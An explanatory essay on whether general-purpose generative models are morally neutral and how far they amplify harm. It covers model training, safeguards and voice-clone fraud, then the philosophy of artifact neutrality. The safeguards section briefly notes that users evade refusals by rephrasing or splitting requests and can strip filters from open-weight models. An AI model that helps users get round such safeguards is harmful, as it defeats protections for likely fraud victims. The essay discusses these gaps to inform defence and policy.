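# Are general-purpose generative models morally neutral, and how far do they amplify harmful human action?

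## What generative models are, and what "neutral", "unfiltered" and "amplify" mean

General-purpose generative models are programs that produce new text, images, video, audio or code on request. Developers train them on very large collections of data, and the resulting models can do many tasks that their developers didn't specify in advance. A single language model can draft letters, translate recipes and write software. Some people call these models morally neutral tools, whose effects depend on the person using them. Others think a tool this capable and cheap will multiply wrongdoing unless its developers build limits into it.

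Some generative models turn text into speech and can copy a voice from a short recording. A blind person can use such a model to listen to a novel, and the Royal National Institute of Blind People (RNIB), a British charity, notes that local libraries increasingly offer books in synthetic speech. A fraudster can give the same model a clip of a young man's voice and a short script, then use the result in a call to his grandmother. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) describes such a call in a consumer alert, in which a panicked grandson seems to say that he has wrecked the car, landed in jail and needs money. In both cases the model turns text into speech. A technology that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends is called dual use.

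### How the models learn

A language model is a neural network: layers of simple calculating units, joined by connections whose adjustable strengths engineers call weights. Developers cut the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text the network gives every possible next token a probability, and the training algorithm nudges the weights so that the token that really came next would have scored higher. The probability of a text of n tokens is the product of the separate steps:

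p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training raises this product for the texts in the collection. To write something new, the program picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The resulting text is statistically plausible, as Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich point out in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024), but it may be false.

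Speech models can work in the same way once sound has been turned into tokens. *TontaubeV1* (Cremer and Cremer, 2026) describes a model that divides each second of sound into 12.5 frames. A network adapted from a language model reads the text and predicts one token per frame, which carries the words and their timing. Three smaller networks then add acoustic detail. The model was trained on about 200,000 hours of speech paired with text, mostly from public-domain audiobooks and open speech collections. If a user supplies up to a minute of recorded speech, the model speaks the new text in that voice. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a similar model, trained on more than five million hours of speech in ten languages, that can copy a voice from three seconds of recording.

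Many image and video generators use a different method, diffusion. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a fixed procedure that gradually turns real data into random noise, and a network that learns to reverse it. The network is trained on pictures with different amounts of noise and learns to remove some of it. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps, guided by the user's description. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, diffusion lagged behind rival methods in picture quality until Ho and colleagues improved the design.

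These training goals largely explain why one model serves thousands of purposes. To predict the next token in cookery books, court judgments and computer code, a network must learn patterns in all of them, and the user's request then determines which ones it uses. A small addition can give a model a new use. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) starts from a model that made videos with sound but gave users no control over whose voice was heard. The researchers added one layer and trained for a comparatively short time. On a test of 674 speaker-text pairs, the enlarged model matched the speakers' voices more closely than five dedicated voice-cloning systems.

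A speech model such as TontaubeV1 receives text, an optional recording, and labels for language and style, but not the user's purpose. It therefore cannot determine whether "Grandma, I'm in trouble" is dialogue from a novel or the opening of a fraud.

### Base model, trained model and product

A base model has only learned to predict or reproduce its data. If it is asked a question, it may well respond with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. Developers therefore train it further, in a second stage called post-training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how people supply example answers or rate the model's own answers, and the algorithm makes the preferred kind more likely. This trains a language model to follow instructions and also to refuse some of them.

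GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. The difference matters when somebody reports that "the AI" refused or complied, because a refusal may come from the model's training or from a filter that the company placed in front of it. A user who obtains the model alone is not subject to that filter.

### What each safeguard can stop

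Developers place safeguards at several points. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this strategy defence in depth: every safeguard has gaps, but a later one may stop what an earlier one let through.

Developers can first limit a model's abilities when they select its training data. A model trained without virology papers knows less about viruses, and an image generator trained without nude images is worse at producing fake ones. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this method seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. It does little to prevent scams in which a synthetic voice poses as someone's grandson, because the recordings that teach a model to read a novel aloud well also teach it to sound like a person.

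Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests based on their content. A chat model may decline to write a script in which a grandson begs for bail money, for example. Users get around such refusals by rephrasing the request or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. A request for the same scene as part of a short story might also come from a writer acting in good faith. A speech model that reads out whatever text it receives has no refusal step unless its makers add one.

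Classifiers are separate programs that compare content with a written policy. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, distinguishes input classifiers, which screen what users send, from output classifiers, which screen what the model produces. Both have to be fast because the user is waiting. A speech service could screen scripts for urgent pleas for money, but it would also flag some harmless scripts, such as passages from crime novels.

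Account rules deal with who is asking and how often. An account that produces the same plea in four hundred different voices does not resemble a novel reader's account, and the provider can limit, log or close it. Providers differ in how far they go. *Beyond Training* (2026), which catalogues controls on models in use, lists classifiers on Anthropic's servers that can stop an answer partway through. OpenAI recommends that businesses building on its models check who their customers are, but its platform does not enforce this.

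Watermarks and other marks of origin help people trace generated material, but they don't help a grandmother who hears a generated voice on an ordinary telephone.

An unfiltered model is one that a provider offers without these safeguards, or from which somebody has removed them. Models can be unfiltered to different degrees. A base model has had no training to refuse, but its developer may have cleaned its data. When a user tricks a hosted chat model into answering, the provider still logs the account's activity. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, observes that religion, culture and personal belief shape what people consider fit to generate, so every filter favours some people's views over others'. Removing the filter undoes that choice, but the model still reflects its developers' earlier judgements about which data to collect and which functions to build.

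### Hosted and open-weight models

Most of the later safeguards depend on who runs the model. A hosted model stays on the provider's computers, and users send requests to it through a website or a programming interface. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run or change it outside the developer's control. Solaiman sets out six levels of access between fully closed and fully open. With hosted access, the provider can watch for risky behaviour, limit requests and withdraw access. Downloadable access makes all three hard, and users can switch off content filters. Mitra and colleagues add that logs let an operator find gaps in its moderation afterwards, which nobody can do for a model whose weights are already in circulation.

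Release is also hard to undo. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI first offered its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and that the weights leaked twelve days later. Websites can take copies down, which deters casual users, but a determined person can still find or keep one.

In 2023 many people still couldn't run large models because the hardware was too expensive. That barrier is low for speech models. Cremer and Cremer report that TontaubeV1 runs on a single consumer graphics card and starts producing speech after about a fifth of a second. They published the weights under a licence that restricts use, but people willing to break the licence can ignore those restrictions. Open weights also let blind people have private letters read aloud at home without sending them to a company.

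### Misuse and amplification

Misuse means that a person or organisation deliberately uses a model to do something harmful. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar definition, which excludes accidents and harm from model malfunctions but also includes attacks on models. TontaubeV1 sometimes omits or alters words. If it dropped "not" from a medicine leaflet and the listener took the wrong dose, the harm would be serious but would not count as misuse.

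A tool amplifies harmful action when it increases the number of harmful acts people commit, their reach (how many people each act affects), their severity (how badly each act hurts those it harms) or their success (how often they achieve their aim). Marchal and colleagues use "scaling and amplification" more narrowly, for the tactic of automating or enlarging a workflow, whether or not the person using it gains anything.

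For telephone fraud the four dimensions combine by multiplication:

total loss = number of schemes × households called per scheme × share that pay × loss per victim

Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 phone scams each reach 50 households, 1% of households pay, and each victim loses $3,000. The total loss is $300,000. Cloned voices then become common and the number of scams triples, but families grow wary and only 0.5% pay. The total loss still rises to $450,000, though a study that measured only the success rate would show a decline.

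Because this definition covers only what is "caused by a tool", a fraud committed with a cloned voice adds nothing to the total if it would have worked just as well without one. Grandparent scams are older than voice cloning, and callers can still run them without it. The FTC's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* mentions fake lawyers and police officers, names found on social media, and guesswork. Researchers use two terms to compare what people can do with and without a model. Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance caused by access to a model, measured against a stated alternative such as internet search. Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk from one release to the next can add up to a large one.

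### Three claims behind the word "neutral"

People who call a model neutral may mean that it has no values, that it favours no use, or that only the user is to blame for what happens. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

Philosophers disagree about whether the design of an object can embody a value. According to the neutrality thesis, technological artifacts cannot embody values, and only people can be praised or blamed. Its opponents call some artifacts value-laden, meaning that their design or function itself favours or opposes some moral value. That the model has no values seems obvious if it means that TontaubeV1 feels no pity for the grandmother, but that is a different claim from the neutrality thesis.

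Whether a model favours some uses over others is largely a factual question about what it makes easy. Any pleasant voice can read a novel aloud to a blind person, but a fraudster impersonating someone's grandson needs the grandson's voice. A developer who offers only preset voices therefore meets most of the blind reader's needs and few of the fraudster's, while a model that can clone a voice from a three-second recording helps the fraudster a great deal. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* describes one version that copies a voice from a recording and another that speaks in preset voices, and the team released the whole family for download. The two versions lend themselves to different uses, whether or not objects can have values.

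Even if a tool is neutral, the person who supplies it can share the blame for its misuse, as a shopkeeper does who sells a kitchen knife to a man who has just threatened his neighbour. Cremer and Cremer name impersonation and fraud as risks of their model. They hold users responsible for the consent of the people whose voices they supply, and say that businesses deploying the model should verify callers, keep logs and have a procedure for abuse. This leaves open what the model's makers owe. When Solaiman wrote, about half of the researchers surveyed in the field thought developers should bear responsibility for misuse of what they release.

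Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. Only argument, not crime figures, can settle whether artifacts embody values, because the dispute is over what would count as embodying one. Researchers can test whether a model favours some uses by giving the same requests to versions with strong, weak and no safeguards and comparing the responses. Judging blame requires both moral premises and facts about what developers could foresee and prevent, which their release documents and misuse reports can help establish.

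The claim that models amplify harm is empirical and draws on the widest range of evidence. Experiments in which people can hand a dishonest task to a machine help show whether the number of harmful acts rises, because delegation may reduce the discomfort or loss of self-respect people expect from doing something they believe to be wrong. Deception experiments help show whether such acts succeed. In one that *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, people took cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases, though someone who mistakes a voice may not go on to send money. Trials of skill measure uplift. Incident collections document what has happened and by what means, but they cannot give a rate, partly because victims of fraud are often too embarrassed to report it. Crime statistics and victim surveys come closest to measuring total harm, but they also make it hardest to separate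 the model's contribution from everything else that changed in the same years.

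## The philosophical argument over whether technology is morally neutral

The best-known version of the neutrality thesis is "Guns don't kill people, people kill people", a slogan of the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby. People who repeat it accept that a gun can serve good or bad ends, but they think the good or bad lies entirely in what somebody does with it. The linguist Noam Chomsky reportedly made the same point about a hammer, which can build a house or crush a skull. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, observes that people often treat the thesis as obvious and rarely argue for it. *On Guns and other Devices* contrasts the slogan with the rival view that a society where guns circulate freely differs from one that strictly controls them.

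According to *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, defenders of the neutrality thesis hold that nobody should stop the creation of new artifacts, because the people who use them are to blame for their effects.

### A strong and a weak version

The debate is mostly about technological artifacts, which are things people make on purpose to do something, such as hammers, bridges and sea dikes. Heyndels states the strong version of the neutrality thesis as the claim that such artifacts necessarily do not embody moral values. The word "necessarily" extends the claim from existing artifacts to every artifact that anyone could make, so one possible counterexample is enough to refute it, even if nobody ever builds it.

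Opponents of the strong thesis therefore don't have to find values in hammers or spoons. If one imaginable machine embodies cruelty, the thesis is false, but most real tools could still be neutral.

According to the weak version, artifacts can embody values, but the values always conflict and cancel each other out. For example, a pistol might embody security and violence equally. Heyndels doubts that anyone can add and subtract values like this, or that they would always sum to zero, but focuses on the strong version because most of the recent literature does.

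Kroes and Verbeek, in their edited collection *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014), explain that traditional ethics judges only agents and their acts. This older view implies that both sides are confused, because calling a gun either "bad" or "morally neutral" is a category mistake, like calling a number heavy.

### Pitt's demand to see the values

The most developed defence of neutrality comes from Pitt (2014), in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"*. Heyndels summarises its main argument in two premises and a conclusion:

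1. If artifacts embody moral values, people must be able to identify those values empirically from the artifacts.
2. People cannot identify moral values empirically from artifacts.
3. Therefore artifacts do not embody moral values.

Pitt supports the second premise with the example of a highway overpass. Its blueprint gives numbers for the height of the overpass and the depth of the roadbed, but neither is marked as a value. The finished structure contains bricks, stones and pavement, and Pitt asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh. He adds that people see different things in the same object. The football stadium at Virginia Tech, his university, may mean prestige to the president and a step towards a professional career to the players, so it is unclear whose values it would embody.

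Pitt's fallback argument is that even if technology is value-laden, saying so is trivial. Engineers who consider a cheaper way of casting a concrete ceiling must decide how much proof of safety to demand, and that decision involves values. If the decision makes the ceiling value-laden, then everything else that results from a human decision is value-laden too, and the claim would no longer be about technology in particular.

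Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), rejects both premises. Against the first, Miller argues that a value can be present even if no one can detect it. A blind woman may love archery but be unable to recognise a good archer. Bars that divide a city bench into seats stop homeless people from lying down, but few passers-by notice this purpose. Miller thinks values in technology are effective partly because people overlook them.

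Heyndels agrees that Pitt is wrong but finds Miller's examples unconvincing. Heyndels argues that the blind woman might recognise a good archer from the way the archer talks or draws the bow. "Identifiable" also need only mean identifiable by somebody with the right skills, as a programmer can find a rule in a social network's code that boosts the owner's posts. The bench's purpose may therefore be hard to identify, but not impossible. This deals with Miller's examples but gives no positive reason to accept the first premise, which Pitt never explicitly defends.

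Miller disputes the second premise, arguing that people can sometimes identify an artifact's values from the artifact itself or its design documents. For example, one computer game teaches girls to program, and its design documents list autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. A danger sign embodies safety in its shape and reflective surface as well as its message, because it can protect people only if they can read it. Miller proposes that, in general, an artifact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and if those features have no other reasonable justification.

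The last condition is hard to meet, since the bench would fail the test if its bars also helped elderly people stand up. The test works best for objects with a single purpose and gives little guidance on objects whose features serve many purposes.

Heyndels raises a different problem, which is that Pitt can answer every example as long as both sides treat an artifact as just a physical object. A defender of neutrality can grant that a warning needs the right metal and paint, and still maintain that the metal and paint themselves are neutral.

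### Describing an artifact by its function

Heyndels therefore argues against the assumption that artifacts are just physical objects. Physics can describe a hammer's mass and shape, but not whether it is a bad hammer, or whether a car has malfunctioned. A thing malfunctions when it fails to do what it is for, so nobody can properly describe it as a hammer or a car without mentioning its function. Engineers routinely describe artifacts this way.

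Functions are also open to research. Heyndels distinguishes functions that help explain why an artifact exists from functions that consist in contributing to some larger system. Either kind may be intended or unintended:

| | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| Explains why the artifact exists | A sea dike protects people from floods | A totem pole strengthens a tribe's sense of identity, though nobody planned this |
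| Contributes to a larger system | The dike works with pumps and canals to control water | A camera that tracks white faces but not black ones adds to social inequality |

Historians use documents and testimony to work out what a maker intended. Sociologists and anthropologists look for functions that an object's users may not know about. Heyndels argues that denying that anyone can identify functions would mean dismissing the established methods of these disciplines.

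Functions are linked to values through intentions, which people can approve or condemn. The Nazis built gas chambers to murder people and used them mainly for that. Evidence of both facts justifies saying that the gas chambers embody an evil value. Later users matter as well as designers. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing people, but others have used it for that. Heyndels thinks an artifact can come to embody a different value if most of its uses differ morally from its original purpose. The camera in the table goes against fairness even if its designers meant no harm, and their ignorance may itself deserve blame.

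This is a good answer to Pitt's question about colour and weight. A historian who establishes why somebody built a thing has made an empirical discovery about it, even though weighing it would not have revealed the reason. The step from function to value is less secure, because Pitt could reply that the historian has discovered an evil intention, and that the evil belongs to the person who had it. Heyndels, who ultimately traces the values that artifacts embody to human intentions or culpable carelessness, concedes part of this. The two sides could then agree on every fact about the gas chambers and still disagree about whether the evil is in them or only in the people who built and ran them.

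### Winner's bridges

*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) argues that machines and structures can embody forms of power and authority. The most famous example in this debate is its account of some two hundred low overpasses on Long Island, many with as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb. According to Winner, Robert Moses, who directed the building of roads, parks and bridges in New York from the 1920s, wanted the overpasses low so that buses could not pass. Poor and black New Yorkers, who depended on buses, would then have trouble reaching the beaches.

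Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, calls the bridge story counterfactual. Winner took it from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, and Joerges traces Caro's account to two interviews, one with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and one with Lee Koppelman, a planner who described noticing the low bridges almost half a century after Moses gave the order. Scholars then changed the story as they repeated it. One German article made Moses an architect and the parkways the only roads to the beaches, though Winner had written neither.

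This dispute hardly affects the strong thesis. The example supports that thesis as long as a planner could build low bridges to keep black people away from a beach, even if Moses never did so. The dispute matters much more to the broader question of how often designers build a social order into physical structures. Joerges regards the bridges as Winner's only immediately plausible real case of someone doing this deliberately, so without them there is little evidence on that question.

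Pitt also objects that if bus manufacturers had responded with lower buses, black New Yorkers could have reached the beaches whatever Moses wanted. Miller thinks this shows only that consequences are a fallible guide to the values in an artifact. But it also shows that a structure's effects depend on its surroundings, which any account of embodied values has to allow for.

### The sea dike and the knife

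Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes offer such an account in the same collection as Pitt's chapter. They distinguish final values, which people care about for their own sake, from instrumental value, which a thing has as a means to something else. Everyone agrees that a tool can be useful, so the dispute is about whether it can also embody a final value such as safety.

Van de Poel and Kroes argue that the function of a sea dike, their main example, is hardly distinguishable from the value of safety. A dike keeps the sea from flooding the land behind it, and engineers and lawmakers set requirements for dikes with the inhabitants' safety in mind. The function of a kitchen knife, by contrast, is to cut, and although cutting bread may contribute to somebody's health, health is not part of that function. For the same reason, they say that a speed bump embodies traffic safety, while a hygrometer,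 which a museum may use to protect its paintings, just measures humidity.

In their definition, an artifact embodies a value if its designed features have the potential to achieve or contribute to that value in suitable circumstances, and if they have this potential because somebody designed the artifact for that value. This separates three things that people easily run together:

- Intended value is what the designers were aiming at. A dike that engineers designed for safety but that would collapse in the first storm has only this.
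- Embodied value is the potential that they succeeded in building into the artifact. A sound dike has it even before a storm comes.
- Realised value is what the artifact achieves in use. It depends on the people and conditions around it.

Pitt's example of lower buses is therefore not a problem for this view. Lower buses would prevent the bridges in Winner's story from having their racist effect, but would not change what Moses designed them to do. Van de Poel and Kroes treat the exclusion of black people as an intended side effect, because the function of an overpass is still to carry one road over another.

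They also consider the objection that people who condemn such a bridge are really condemning its designer. They answer that we can judge an object differently from its designer. We may admire a pacemaker because its makers designed it to save lives. If they had designed it so badly that it would probably kill the patient, we might still admire their intentions, but we would have no reason to admire the pacemaker. A defender of neutrality could reply that the working pacemaker is simply more useful. That reply is harder to make about the dike, because it is hard to explain the dike's usefulness without mentioning people's safety.

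If we accept that safety is part of the dike's function, the strong thesis is false. The account still leaves many tools neutral, including the ordinary knife. It also barely covers unintended harm. Cars pollute because of their design, for example, but van de Poel and Kroes only give examples of features that designers intended. Heyndels counts unintended harm as well.

Pitt's charge of triviality would still apply if "the dike embodies safety" meant only that some engineers once cared about safety. Miller answers that values in a material structure can outlast the people who put them there. The New York subway has many staircases and few elevators. Making it accessible to disabled people now would mean digging up much of the system and moving water pipes and electrical lines, so the stations can't change nearly as fast as New Yorkers' attitudes toward disability. The claim that a structure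 embodies values therefore means more than that its designers held them, although a defender of neutrality could describe the same facts as the lasting effects of old decisions.

### Harm without bad intentions

Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, defines technology as neutral if an invention can do more harm than good only when people have "vicious" preferences that affect how they use it, or when decent users act out of ignorance. On this definition, an invention can likewise do more good than harm only when people have "minimally decent" preferences, or when vicious users act out of ignorance.

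A preference is vicious if merely having it shows a vice that deserves condemnation, such as cruelty or greed. Every other preference is minimally decent. This is a low standard, which a person can meet while struggling to keep to a diet or refusing to make major sacrifices for others as a matter of routine. Only preferences that affect the use of the technology count. A wish to stay dry affects whether someone uses an umbrella, but a taste for pizza normally does not.

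Morrow first gives the best case for neutrality. An invention affects the world only when somebody uses it, or when others react to the possibility that somebody will. When a use has bad effects overall, the fault lies in the user's vicious preference if they knew it would, or in their ignorance if they didn't. Thalidomide, an anti-nausea drug with disastrous side effects that its makers and users may not have foreseen, is an example of ignorance. The same reasoning applies to good effects, so we don't need to attribute anything good or bad to the technology in any of these cases.

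By this definition, even the Nazi gas chambers, Heyndels's clearest counterexample to the strong thesis, could be neutral, because their effects depended on the vicious preferences of the people who ordered them. So refuting Pitt does not by itself refute the view that bad people or ignorance explain all the harm that technology does.

Morrow's objection to this view starts with the claim that an invention reduces the money, time, effort or discomfort it takes to reach some goal. A theatre lover who lives three hours from New York may settle for local shows until a fast train makes Broadway worth the trip. Her behavior changes even though her preferences stay the same. In the same way, an invention can lead decent people to do things that together cause serious harm.

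One way this can happen is through a collective-action problem, in which each person gains by doing something that leaves the group worse off if everyone does it. The philosopher John Danaher explains Morrow's argument with the case of overfishing in a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Local fishermen can share a stock of fish indefinitely if everyone keeps to a quota, but each can earn more by exceeding it. Overfishing is hard with a fishing rod, but industrial equipment makes it easy.

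Some made-up numbers show how the incentive changes. Ten fishermen share a bay. An extra tonne of fish sells for $1,000 but reduces the value of future catches by $2,000, a loss the ten share equally.

- With simple gear, the extra tonne costs $900 to catch. The fisherman who catches it loses $100 overall (1,000 − 900 − 200), so he leaves it in the sea.
- With industrial gear, it costs $300 to catch. He now gains $500 (1,000 − 300 − 200), so he catches it.
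- If all ten do the same, each of them bears $2,000 in lost future catches and ends up $1,300 worse off (1,000 − 300 − 2,000).

The fishermen's preferences do not change, and none of them wants to harm the others. The argument for neutrality does not cover this case because it deals only with one user choosing one effect, while here the damage comes from many choices combined.

Morrow's other example is delayed gratification. People tend to undervalue future benefits, so they watch a series on Saturday afternoon when they would gain more in the long run from learning an instrument. A technology that makes instant pleasures easier to get makes this mistake more likely. Morrow counts ordinary impatience as minimally decent, so again no vicious preference is needed to explain the bad result.

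### Danaher's doubts

Danaher finds the premise plausible, since technology clearly makes some options easier, but he is less sure that users are blameless. A fisherman who understands how overfishing works and knows he is contributing to it seems to deserve some blame. The made-up numbers support this doubt, since each fisherman gains $500 by imposing a loss of $1,800 on the other nine. Danaher would likewise accept some of the blame for spending a whole afternoon on a streaming service, given what he knows about human motivation, though he would forgive an occasional lapse.

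If the fisherman doesn't know about the damage he is causing, Morrow faces a different problem, because the definition of neutrality makes an exception for ignorance and the damage would again count as the user's doing. Morrow's argument therefore needs people who understand the consequences and still don't deserve condemnation. Danaher suggests that only blameworthy ignorance should count in favour of neutrality. This would help Morrow, because harm done by innocently ignorant users would then be evidence against neutrality.

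Morrow replies to the charge that users are to blame by arguing that morality can demand only so much of people. A fisherman who holds back alone gives up $500 and still suffers from everyone else's fishing. Inventors have to expect people with ordinary weaknesses to use what they make. How convincing this is depends on how large a sacrifice we think decency requires, and reasonable people will disagree about that. But even if every fisherman deserves some blame, industrial gear still helps explain why the bay has fewer fish, because it lowers the cost of fishing.

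Danaher also notes that in all of Morrow's examples, technology encourages bad outcomes. Cheap surveillance could make fishing quotas easier to enforce, and cheaper medicines could reach more people. If users don't deserve all the blame for bad effects, they presumably don't deserve all the credit for good ones either.

Deliberate wrongdoing largely falls outside Morrow's main argument. A fraudster who uses a new tool to rob pensioners has a vicious preference, so under the definition the harm is due to him. Morrow does suggest extending the model to people with mixed motives, who have some vicious preferences but are reluctant to act on them. A tool that made it easier to overcome that reluctance could increase the harm they do without making anyone's character worse.

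### Technologies with two charges

In *On Good and Evil* (2023), an essay for OEB Insights, the philosopher Luciano Floridi rejects the common argument that a technology is neutral because it has both good and bad uses. A ball may stay still because nothing is pushing it, or because two equal forces are pushing it in opposite directions. Floridi calls the first state neutral and the second static. He thinks that no technology is ever neutral, because people always design it with some values, users and uses in mind. He describes technologies as "double-charged", with forces pushing towards both good and evil, and one force may be much stronger than the other.

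The fact that a tool has more than one possible use does not show that it is morally neutral, because it may serve some uses better than others. A child's small, blunt knife can spread butter but can hardly kill anyone. A bayonet is long and sharp enough to reach a person's heart, but it is hard to spread chocolate paste with one.

Floridi treats dual use as an empirical matter and double charge as an ethical one. A supporter and a critic of nuclear weapons can agree that nuclear technology has civilian and military uses. The supporter may think it does more good than evil in both, while the critic thinks the evil outweighs the good in the military case.

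This account is close to Heyndels's weak version of the neutrality thesis, in which opposing values always cancel out. Floridi accepts that the forces may be nearly equal in some artifacts, such as an ordinary knife, but does not accept that they are equal in all artifacts. Van de Poel and Kroes would instead say that the knife embodies no final value. In practice, the two descriptions may differ little.

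The weakness of Floridi's account is that he gives no way to measure moral forces, which, unlike physical ones, have no units. He nevertheless asserts that the good force is much stronger in digital technology, including AI. His claim that every design involves values, even the design of chopsticks and forks, is also open to Pitt's objection that such claims are trivial. Comparing a bayonet with a butter knife is more informative, because anyone can check which makes stabbing easier.

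### What follows for makers

Pitt worries that people who deny neutrality will blame machines for their own actions. *All Technology is Value-neutral* likewise calls humans "value makers" and says they are responsible for resisting enslavement to technology. Miller replies that technology's makers can also use the neutrality thesis to avoid responsibility, as arms dealers do when they say they only supply tools. Albert Speer, an architect who became Nazi Germany's armaments minister, later admitted that he had exploited technicians' devotion to their work. He thought the apparent neutrality of technology had left the technicians without scruples.

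Miller goes further and argues that the neutrality thesis would weaken the case against building death camps, because engineers would have to weigh the camps' good uses against their bad ones. This does not follow, because, as Morrow points out, a defender of neutrality can accept that some technologies have no morally acceptable use and say that only bad people would use them. Such a defender has good reason to condemn an engineer who builds one.

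None of these philosophers excuses people by blaming objects. Heyndels holds that people remain the proper targets of blame even when artifacts embody values. Pitt ends his chapter in Kroes and Verbeek's collection by calling the choice between blaming guns and blaming people a false one, and then names people as the culprit. But blaming people can also mean blaming designers, sellers and regulators. Floridi mentions one choice they face, whether to make guns that fire only for a verified user, which could prevent some shootings.

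## Whether the neutrality argument holds for generative models

Most of the neutrality debate concerns guns, bridges, dikes and other objects that do one main thing, and only when somebody uses them. A generative model can do thousands of things, which seems to support the neutrality thesis. But it also learns from text full of moral opinions, and in some products it determines its own next step. Both of these facts seem to count against the thesis.

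Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, distinguish a narrow neutrality thesis, which concerns only moral values such as honesty and fairness, from a broad one that also covers stereotypes, ideologies and cultural perspectives. A model that leans towards one country's politics would refute the broad thesis but not necessarily the narrow one. They also point out that almost nobody takes "laden with values" literally. The phrase usually means that an artifact's design alone gives people good reason to expect the effects of using it to agree with a particular value. In this sense, a sound sea dike carries the value of safety but a hammer does not.

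### A tool with no single function

Heyndels quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry, who thinks that no object or algorithm is good or evil in itself. Her example is GPS, which "was invented to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas". The point looks even stronger for a generative model, because a language model has no main use to depart from, whereas GPS has one function, which is to tell people where they are.

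Van de Poel and Kroes based their case against neutrality on function. A base language model is made to continue text, and a speech model such as TontaubeV1 is made to read text aloud. Both functions are closer to cutting with a kitchen knife, their example of a neutral technology, than to protecting against floods with a dike.

One answer is that people rarely use a bare model. A company might take a general image model and sell it inside an app that undresses people in photographs. The app has an obvious and bad function, even though the model's weights are unchanged. Heyndels notes that "technology" can also mean a whole system of equipment and people working together on a task, and a chat service with its filters, staff and account rules fits that description. Function is therefore still a good guide to many products, though a poor one to the general model underneath.

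A more ambitious answer relies on functions that nobody intended. Heyndels counts these against neutrality when they are harmful, as with a camera that fails to track black faces. Fraud with cloned voices could be such a function, and developers can foresee it, since Cremer and Cremer name it as a risk of their own model. According to Swoboda and Lauwaert, van de Poel holds that a value must be intended before it can count against neutrality, while critics such as Klenk and Tollon reply that it is enough if the design makes the effect likely.

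But an effect can be foreseeable without being likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 100,000 cloned clips serves a fraud. Someone who knows only the design should not expect any particular clip to be fraudulent. But if people make a billion clips, about 10,000 will be, and the developer can predict this. Harm from kitchen knives is foreseeable in the same way, since some buyer will eventually stab somebody. If foreseeable harm by a small minority made an artifact value-laden, nearly every tool would be value-laden, and Pitt could fairly call the claim trivial.

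Foreseeable functions are more informative about single features, such as the choice between preset and cloned voices. A speech model could also require the speaker to read a consent sentence aloud before it clones their voice. Leaving out that step helps a fraudster with a clip from social media much more than it helps a woman who wants to preserve her own voice before an operation. This only partly makes up for the missing function, because it lets people criticise particular design decisions but doesn't show that a general-purpose model as such favours harm.

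### Values absorbed from the training data

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) defines values as systematic preferences, criteria by which somebody consistently ranks some options above others. He argues that language models absorb human values, along with human knowledge, from their training text. He thinks this is part of what makes them useful, because values help to pick out what is relevant. A model asked to plan a six-year-old's party will suggest cake and not whisky, although the request never mentioned alcohol.

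In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) tested whether an early base version of OpenAI's GPT-3 preserved the values in texts it summarized. The model had learned from text that was about 93% English and had received little further training. Between July and October 2021, the researchers, who had ties to ten countries, gave it laws, speeches and philosophical works with clear moral positions, often ones that most Americans do not share. They asked for a short summary or for one that a second grader could understand. They ran each English text six times and most others ten to twelve times, then judged the summaries together.

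| Text | Value in the original | Summaries that kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Australian firearms law | Public safety comes before gun ownership | 4 of 6 |
| Simone de Beauvoir, *The Second Sex* | Criticism of men's wish to dominate women | 3 of 9 |
| Angela Merkel's 2015 speech on refugees | A constitutional duty to people in flight | 6 of 20 |
| French government text on secularism | Secularism unites citizens and protects freedom | 1 of 12 |
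| UN convention on discrimination against women | Equal rights to decide about having children | 7 of 8 |

One summary of the firearms law predicted the end of the right to self-defence and urged Australians to have their representatives vote against the bill. De Beauvoir's irony about men who enjoy conquering a woman's resistance became dating advice that women find nice men boring. Half of the Merkel summaries departed from her position, some towards limiting immigration. Several summaries of the French text recast secularism as a defence against Islam.

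Johnson and colleagues read these changes as an American "accent". They note, for example, that 28.3% of Americans in the World Values Survey had carried a weapon for security, against 4.7% of Australians. The results fit this reading, but other explanations are possible. The team looked for texts that would clash with American opinion and scored the results itself, and nobody can repeat the test exactly because the model is no longer available. Some failures look like poor comprehension. GPT-3 struggled with Lithuanian and garbled the history in a Lithuanian president's speech. It also badly distorted a speech by Malcolm X, who was American.

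The UN convention is the most interesting exception, because the United States is one of the few countries that have not ratified it. Johnson and colleagues suggest that documents negotiated by many nations contain wording that is harder to distort. Plain legal prose may also partly explain the result, since the firearms law was also preserved fairly well, but a handful of runs per text is too few to tell.

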